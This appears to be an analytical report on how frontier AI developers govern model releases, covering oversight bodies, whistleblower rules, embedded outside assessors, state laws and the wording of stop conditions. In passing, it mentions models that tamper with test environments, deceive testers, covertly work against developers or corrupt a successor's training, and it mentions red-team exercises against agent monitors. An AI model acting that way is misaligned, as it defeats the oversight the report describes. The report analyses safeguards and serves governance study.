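| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and RSO | "The appropriate governance function" |
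| Can overrule | Board | Not specified, but the board and the LTBT must also approve a case that relies heavily on marginal risk | Not specified |
| Must be told | The board's safety committee has access to the process | Board and LTBT | Not specified for release decisions |

Microsoft's executives decide after receiving a recommendation, a procedure close to OpenAI's. METR lists accountability as a common element of companies' frameworks, but defines it broadly as plans for internal and external oversight that encourage a company to carry out its policy. A company can meet this definition without naming anyone who could refuse a release.

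### The three lines of defence

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, which risk managers call the three lines of defence. At a bank, traders take risks to make money and are expected to manage those risks day to day. A separate risk and compliance staff sets limits and challenges the traders' decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and they report to the board so that the executives they audit cannot suppress their findings.

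The groups need some independence from each other. For instance, a risk manager whose bonus depends on the traders' profits has a reason to approve a bad trade. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has suggested ways for AI companies to adopt the three lines. He has also argued that developers of frontier models need internal auditors, who could find ineffective safety practices and give the board a more accurate picture of the risk.

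OpenAI is a good company to apply the model to, because it has published the most detail about its internal roles. The risk takers are the research and product teams that train and launch models. The overseers include the SAG and the compliance, legal and security officers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the heads of compliance, legal and security among the people who can propose changes to it, and describes legal and compliance reviews of whether the company's risk managers follow it.

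Safety researchers help build the product when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and oversee it when they test whether someone can get around those refusals. A researcher who does both is checking their own work. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having one group build Heron's filter and another group, under a different manager, attack it.

The SAG is separate from the researchers' daily work, but its advice may come late. OpenAI's usual procedure calls for a Capabilities Report before deployment, when the company has already paid for most of the training and may have set a launch date. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, recommends managing risks before the final training run, partly because doing so is less burdensome. A reviewer who finds a problem before that run has options other than delaying a finished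 product.

OpenAI has the weakest auditing arrangements of the three. It requires independent auditors to check the security controls for models rated High, but neither of its frameworks assigns an auditor to examine capability findings or release decisions and report to the board. The board's safety committee can demand reports from leadership, but it would then depend on information from the executives whose decisions it is supposed to check.

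After Heron's launch, an auditor could use the records to establish when the testers reported the flaw, whether the SAG heard about it, and whether the chief executive had the SAG's advice before approving the release. This could expose a broken process even if nobody had misused the model. It would not show whether the SAG's technical judgement was right, unless the auditor had enough expertise to repeat the analysis. Audits also take time from people who could be doing safety work, though a company that releases models as often as OpenAI makes many decisions, and auditors could review a small sample of them.

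### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI reorganized its safety work in July 2026, when its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Chen (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that one executive would lead both.

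The merger puts risk takers and overseers under the same manager. This could help safety researchers influence a model early in training, when changes are easier. It also means one person may have to choose between a research deadline and an objection from the safety staff. Under separate managers, that disagreement would be more likely to reach the chief executive.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account that OpenAI had assigned the work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI described the change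 as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, the site that published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added this response on August 18 and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

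The two sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those people and their staff still make up a preparedness team. The dispute may be mostly about a name, or it may reflect a change in how closely the specialists work together. OpenAI's statement does not show which is true, because research leaders can report to the same executive whether or not they belong to one team.

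OpenAI says the three research leaders are now responsible for their own subjects, and Jain is responsible for all three. Under the Preparedness Framework, it says, the SAG still reviews the evidence, and the chief executive or a designated person still makes the decision. It is less clear what happened to the post of Head of Preparedness. The Frontier Governance Framework listed this post separately from the Head of Safety Systems in May 2026, but OpenAI's reply mentioned only Jain's position.

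Disbanding the team would not by itself have broken the Preparedness Framework, because the framework assigns no duties to a team of that name. Under the framework, the leader of the safety organization helps oversee how the company carries it out, alongside the SAG. If that leader is now Jain, then Jain both manages the staff who assess the models and helps oversee the process.

Constantin's main concern was that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. Suppose the biology specialists see a reassuringly low score, while the cybersecurity specialists know that the same model can tamper with its test environment. Jain or the SAG could connect the two facts, but only if the reports they receive are detailed enough.

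OpenAI's finding that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities came about a week after the reported end of the team, which is some evidence that the company could still make difficult assessments after the reorganization. But the finding may have relied on tests and threat models that the team had already prepared, so the effects of a less unified structure could take longer to appear.

The people who do the assessments also need to feel able to report bad news. A week after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SAG and two other oversight bodies. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They say that they followed the company's working norms, and that the dismissals have made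 former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts.

The letter gives only their side of the dispute. But if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, changing the SAG's membership or powers would not solve the problem, because the SAG cannot advise anyone to delay Heron if the testers who found the flaw are too frightened to report it.

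## How boards, staff, outside reviewers and the law check those decisions

A tester who is too afraid to tell the Safety Advisory Group about Heron's flaw might still tell a director, an outside reviewer or a regulator. These people see different information, often weeks after customers start using a model, and only a few of them can stop a release.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. Under Anthropic's policy, they receive each Risk Report, along with staff criticisms of the draft, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Neither body votes on an ordinary report. The directors could overrule the executives, as directors of any company can, but they would have to do so on their own initiative.

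The exception is a report in which marginal risk plays a "major role", which the board and the LTBT must both approve. This puts the strongest check on an argument that is easy to abuse, since a company can often find a competitor with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, so executives who wanted to avoid a vote could argue that the risk was low in absolute terms.

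In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) three new powers. The trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, the choice of reviewers requires its approval, and it receives regular briefings on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. The briefings may be the most useful of the three, because the trust can receive them before the executives have approved anything.

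Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and that it should request one next time at the latest. METR still reviewed two sections of the report by agreement with Anthropic. The trust's power to request a review would matter more if Anthropic stopped inviting reviewers.

The LTBT has less say over the policy itself. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust, so the board could weaken a rule over the trust's objections.

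### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says only that the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight" of leadership's decisions. The committee's real power comes from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. In a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general that October, OpenAI agreed that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the commercial company's board.

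The committee could therefore cancel Heron's launch even if the chief executive and the SAG both supported it. But nobody has to ask for its consent, so Heron goes on sale if the committee doesn't hear about the flaw in the three days before the launch. Under Anthropic's rule for marginal risk, by contrast, a report that nobody has voted on remains unapproved.

OpenAI presents material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to the committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, who oversee systemic risk under European rules. The committee also receives unredacted findings from at least one outside assessor.

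Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee uses its power, because it may settle matters in private. Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight it should, though the campaign opposed the restructuring and so has an interest in finding failures. It argues that the attorneys general secured commitments about the kind of decision OpenAI faced after the Hugging Face attack, such as how soon to resume training and testing the same models.

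### What staff can see and report

Employees are in the best position to notice that a published report is misleading, because some of them can compare it with the full version. Anthropic must give its final, unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had to give them to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because it was growing and some information relevant to its risk assessments was too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred people is still a large group to mislead, but the policy does not require any of them to come from outside the teams that build the models.

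These employees can complain, but they can't block a decision. Anthropic must investigate each complaint, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record of its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all complaints, including those Anthropic did not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a complaint that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

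Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who report problems. In March 2026 it published a revised policy that added reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route should help when rules are unclear, because an engineer who wonders whether Heron is "significantly more capable" than earlier models can ask without accusing the RSO of a breach.

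Anthropic also limits its use of non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company. It must not impose one that could discourage current staff, former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the person must be free to disclose that the clause exists. Ordinary confidentiality duties may still apply, so a former employee who is free to call a report misleading might not be allowed to publish the evidence.

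OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers employees to the company's Raising Concerns Policy and promises to investigate possible breaches. In May 2024, after Vox reported that departing employees risked losing vested shares unless they signed non-disparagement agreements, OpenAI said it would release most former staff from them.

The nearest equivalent in Google DeepMind's framework is a mention of procedures for escalating problems. California's SB 53, which covers whistleblowers at large developers, gives staff at all three companies some protection regardless of company policy.

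About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could find that Heron's report never reached the board, but would not judge whether Heron's filter worked well.

### When Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers

Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) requests one. Otherwise, a review of the substance is mandatory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated R&D threshold. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions keep readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each find that a report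 is significantly redacted, and an executive who disagrees can't block the finding.

These conditions exclude many cases. For example, Anthropic could remove most of the evidence about a model that might help with biological weapons, and an outside review would be compulsory only if the model also crossed the research threshold or the LTBT asked for one. GovAI calls the conditions narrow and warns that Anthropic will in the meantime be "grading its own homework". Anthropic answers that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for such reviews, so it is treating the reviews as an experiment. GovAI replies that a commitment to use reviewers would help create those organizations and procedures.

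On November 10, 2026, Anthropic found that it had met the automated R&D threshold, which should trigger the rule. But Anthropic based that finding on its expectations of future models, while the rule applies to a model that crosses the threshold. The company could therefore argue that the rule does not apply because none of its current models is "highly capable". That argument would be hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, since the company would be reporting a dramatic change in its research while keeping the evidence from reviewers.

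Anthropic's outside reviewers must know how to test for dangerous capabilities and how such tests can give misleading results. Anthropic rules out teams whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors also can't have a family or romantic relationship, or share a home, with anyone at the company.

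Anthropic can redact the public report for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must disclose each redaction and try to explain it briefly. Reviewers' copies leave out only what Anthropic needs to redact to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers assess the public report's redactions as well as its reasoning. They can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

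The weakness of these reviews is their timing, since executives have already approved the report when reviewers receive it. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the LTBT getting it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and may eventually require this.

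### What METR found in 2026

METR has done most of the published reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, largely under voluntary agreements and often with access to material the public did not have. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

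In May, METR (2026) assessed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but found that the report did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A survey that small can easily miss a minority view. If one researcher in ten thought a model could automate their work, the chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is

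0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate research. The objection proved right, because the company's November finding concerned such a speed-up.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Later evidence reassured it, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any major field of research. That evidence helps show whether the model was dangerous, but Anthropic could not have used it when deciding to release the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published a second review to match the revision, but advised readers to rely on the first. Readers who relied on the second could have missed how weak the original case was.

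METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. The same section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors but is hardly independent, since the report assesses Claude models.

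The section on automated R&D drew more criticism. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what they call Anthropic's early warning threshold.

They also found that the public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its researchers considerably faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures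 in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic uses a doubling of progress to define its automated R&D threshold. An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a difference far smaller than the likely error in an estimate of this kind. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic's sentence may have accurately reported its central estimate, but readers would not have guessed from it that the company might already have passed the threshold.

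METR published this review on November 5, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. By then, according to METR's *Updates*, it had summarized its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A correction this late can improve the next report but can do little about decisions that relied on the first one.

Outside pressure may nevertheless have affected Anthropic's own finding. The day after METR published its assessment, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the published evidence that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so the reviewers may only have hastened the finding.

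METR also tests the companies' controls by trying to defeat them. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also found new weaknesses. Such tests can provide better evidence than a document review because the assessors don't have to rely on the company's account of how well its safeguards work.

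### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outside testers used to work mainly on models nearly ready for release. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and testers can't assess those risks by questioning a finished model.

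In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the most capable models they were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a pilot. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought. It says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

In September, after the Hugging Face attack, frontier companies committed to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR staff had received such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

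Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

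| Assessor and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not limited to one project | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
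| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records for that run | Independent, though OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
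| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers work with OpenAI's staff | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access. Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

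Transluce, a nonprofit and one of the assessors, agrees with the critics on the main point. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, and it can take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full findings.

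The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious restriction on Transluce. Apollo Research argues for embedded assessors partly because of the danger from unreleased models. If Transluce finds such a model deceiving its testers, the committee will know and has the power to act, but the public will find out only if OpenAI releases the model or decides to disclose the finding.

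According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo Research could look for the gap in the records. If it found no gap and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo Research could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. Readers who know what an assessor couldn't check can give its conclusions less weight.

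Goodfire's role is the least like an independent check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an OpenAI acquisition offer worth more than $5 billion, which suggests the company values its independence. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says it does not meet Altman's promise.

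None of the assessors, at either company, can stop a release.

### What the law requires

Frontier developers also have to answer to governments. The table sets out the main rules that apply to their frameworks.

| Rules | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
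| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, for companies that sign it | Write a framework, publish a summary where necessary and report on each covered model |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the publicity may worry it more than the fine. California's deadline for reporting incidents is five times as long as New York's, and a company that operates in both states will probably meet the shorter one.

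Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, auditors will examine these companies whether or not the companies' own policies call for it. Under Anthropic's current policy, the LTBT can request a review. Otherwise, the company decides whether its models have reached the level at which a review is required.

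California also receives regular summaries of catastrophic risk. GovAI notes that these overlap heavily with Anthropic's Risk Reports, so the state may learn about dangerous models before the public does. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That rule would probably not cover a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2", which matched the company's central estimate. METR could criticise the sentence for giving readers too little information, a higher standard than the law sets.

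The companies make most of the important decisions themselves. OpenAI, for instance, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, but it defines its own risk tiers and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached one. A state can punish a company for breaking its framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic and OpenAI put many of their more ambitious promises in separate voluntary policies, which a regulator may find harder to enforce.

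The EU Code specifies more of a framework's content. To meet it, OpenAI covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, for which its voluntary policy has no thresholds. The company also considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, an exception that a company with frequent releases could use often.

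Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the EU AI Act behind it is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. The Commission can therefore stop a model, but would normally do so after it had reached the market.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, the day the company announced its embedded assessors. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

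If the case reaches trial, a court may have to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, a question the disclosure laws largely leave to the company. The state could also demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which no embedded assessor can do. A finding against OpenAI would give every developer a financial reason to prepare for similar attacks, even where its framework does not require it.

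But a lawsuit is slow, and it concerns harm that has already happened. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after California sued.

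## How stop conditions are written

Boards, reviewers and courts can hold a company to a promise to stop only if the promise is clear enough to show when the company has broken it. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it compared in 2025, but how strictly each condition binds the company depends on its wording.

### The five parts of a stop condition

A complete stop condition settles five things:

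- Trigger: what has to happen before the company must stop.
- Activity: what stops, such as training, use inside the company or public release.
- Declaration: who decides that the trigger has occurred.
- End: what the company must do before it can resume.
- Exceptions: when it may carry on anyway.

The company that built Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, might promise to suspend public access if hired testers get usable weapons instructions from the model. The head of safety would impose the suspension, which would last until a new team had tried for two weeks to get past the repaired filter and failed. Vetted laboratories would keep their access.

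Small changes in wording could let the company avoid keeping this promise. If the trigger were "unacceptable risk", the company could accept the testers' result and still deny that it had to stop. If access could resume once engineers had "strengthened" the filter, a trivial repair would be enough. If the exception applied whenever a rival sold a similar model, the company might never have to stop.

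### The clauses compared

The table breaks five frameworks into these parts. Meta's entry describes its 2025 framework, which it has since revised.

| Framework | Trigger | What stops | Who declares it | What ends it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic can't put in place at once | Release, storage of the weights, and training of equally capable models | Chief executive and RSO | The required safeguards are in place | Equivalent temporary measures; a rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
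| Anthropic 3.4 | A model has reached the automated R&D threshold or soon will, and Anthropic either has a clear lead or knows that all its close rivals are safe | Development and release, "as needed" | Not specified in the clause | A strong safety argument, parity with safe rivals, or loss of the lead | No duty to stop in other situations |
| OpenAI 2 | High: inadequate safeguards. Critical: no specified standard for safeguards | High: release. Critical: further development | Chief executive or a designated person | High: adequate safeguards. Critical: a specified standard, then safeguards that meet it | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
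| Google DeepMind 3.1 | A model has reached a capability level and the remaining risk or the security is unacceptable | Release, some internal uses, and further development if security is inadequate | "The appropriate governance function" for release and high-risk internal use | Acceptable risk and adequate security | Similar models elsewhere with weaker protection; benefits from publishing the weights |
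| Meta (2025) | High: significant help with a catastrophe. Critical: the model uniquely enables one, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | High: release. Critical: development | Company leadership | Mitigations that lower the rating | None listed, but "uniquely" excludes harm that other tools make possible |

The companies mostly control releases through approval, so a model stays inside the company until someone decides to release it. Training, by contrast, is already under way and continues unless someone stops it. Who must act therefore matters more for a promise to halt development than for a promise to delay a launch.

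Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, used from May 2025 to February 2026, has the most detailed stop condition. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would start with temporary measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up. It might block some answers, send questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or move the weights to an isolated network. If several measures were good enough, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least.

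If temporary measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was the security of the weights, it would delete the weights. This is an unusually drastic promise, because deletion would prevent theft but could destroy months of work. Anthropic expected that such restrictions would "rarely" be necessary.

Under a separate rule for training, Anthropic would not train another model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would pause until the security was in place and it had established that this was sufficient. It could then resume training even if its filters were still too weak for a release. This makes sense for misuse, because a model in training has no public users and theft is the main danger. Anthropic also promised to rehearse pauses and to tell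 staff to expect them, which would make a real pause easier to carry out.

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a standard is easier than meeting it, and OpenAI writes the standard itself. But the specification alone would not allow OpenAI to resume freely, because it separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had yet to specify its responses to Critical models. OpenAI had therefore committed to halting development before it knew what resuming would require.

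"Further development" is also ambiguous. It could mean all work on the model, or only work that makes the model more capable. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing model development once a model reached the threshold, to allow time for further protections. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI could defend this by pointing out that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. But someone who had expected all development to stop could reasonably have felt misled, and a definition of "development" would have prevented the dispute.

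Google DeepMind lists conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable "for further development or deployment". It has no separate pause clause, but the conditions imply that a model that fails them must wait. For further development, Google DeepMind requires only adequate security, and it can judge its security adequate if it matches the security other companies give similar models. A model with dangerous abilities and no working filter could therefore remain in training as long as its weights were secure. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. That information could help a government act, but Google DeepMind does not promise to stop training while it waits for an answer.

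### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was a chain of conditions. The company tested a model and tried to show that the model was safely below a threshold. If it could not, it treated the model as having crossed the threshold and applied the matching safeguards. If it could not put those safeguards in place, it restricted the model and paused the relevant training.

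Anthropic could already relax these rules because of a competitor. The original 2023 policy reserved this option for an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the policy's second version broadened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. It put the broader exception in a footnote, where readers could easily miss it.

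Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also drops the promise to pause whenever Anthropic cannot reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the new version's development, describes the move away from implied promises to pause as its biggest change.

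In the current version, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- Anthropic in the lead: if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
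- Competitors have strong safety measures: if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay as needed until it can.
- General upleveling: if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

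Both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and a model counts as highly capable only if it has crossed the automated R&D threshold. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist would therefore not trigger either promise on that basis alone. Anthropic would still have to maintain its existing protections, but GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even the commitments it makes regardless of what competitors do.

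The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic knows too little about its competitors. The table compares the two versions for a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold before Anthropic can provide the safeguards it needs.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Restrict and pause | Delay as needed while the lead lasts |
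| All those close behind can show strong safety | Restrict and pause | Delay as needed to match them |
| At least one close behind has weak safeguards | May lower its requirements | No duty to delay |
| It can't tell | Restrict and pause | Use its best judgement |

The last row is probably the most important, because it concerns evidence about competitors, and companies keep most of that information secret. Version 2.2 let Anthropic excuse itself from stopping only if it had evidence about a competitor, while version 3.4 requires it to stop only if it has evidence about competitors. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

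In April 2026 the company added a sentence clarifying that the three commitments don't prevent it from holding back a model in other circumstances. It now says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but outsiders can almost never tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider something.

If Anthropic decides that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must justify the decision in a Risk Report. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are weaker than the old promise to invest in persuading the government, since Anthropic could comply by reporting a small effort, but stronger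 in that readers will see the reasoning behind the decision.

### Whether Anthropic was "in the lead" in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic found that it had met the automated R&D threshold, which created the first real opportunity to apply the clause about being in the lead. The finding was based partly on future models, but the clause also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If those models were only months away, Anthropic had probably met the first half of the clause.

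The second half is much harder to establish. Anthropic would need to know how capable its competitors' best unreleased models were, how fast those companies were progressing, and whether their next training runs were likely to produce a highly capable model. It would need this information about every serious competitor, including any that publish little. The policy doesn't define "soon", so Anthropic would also have to decide whether six months or two years counted as soon.

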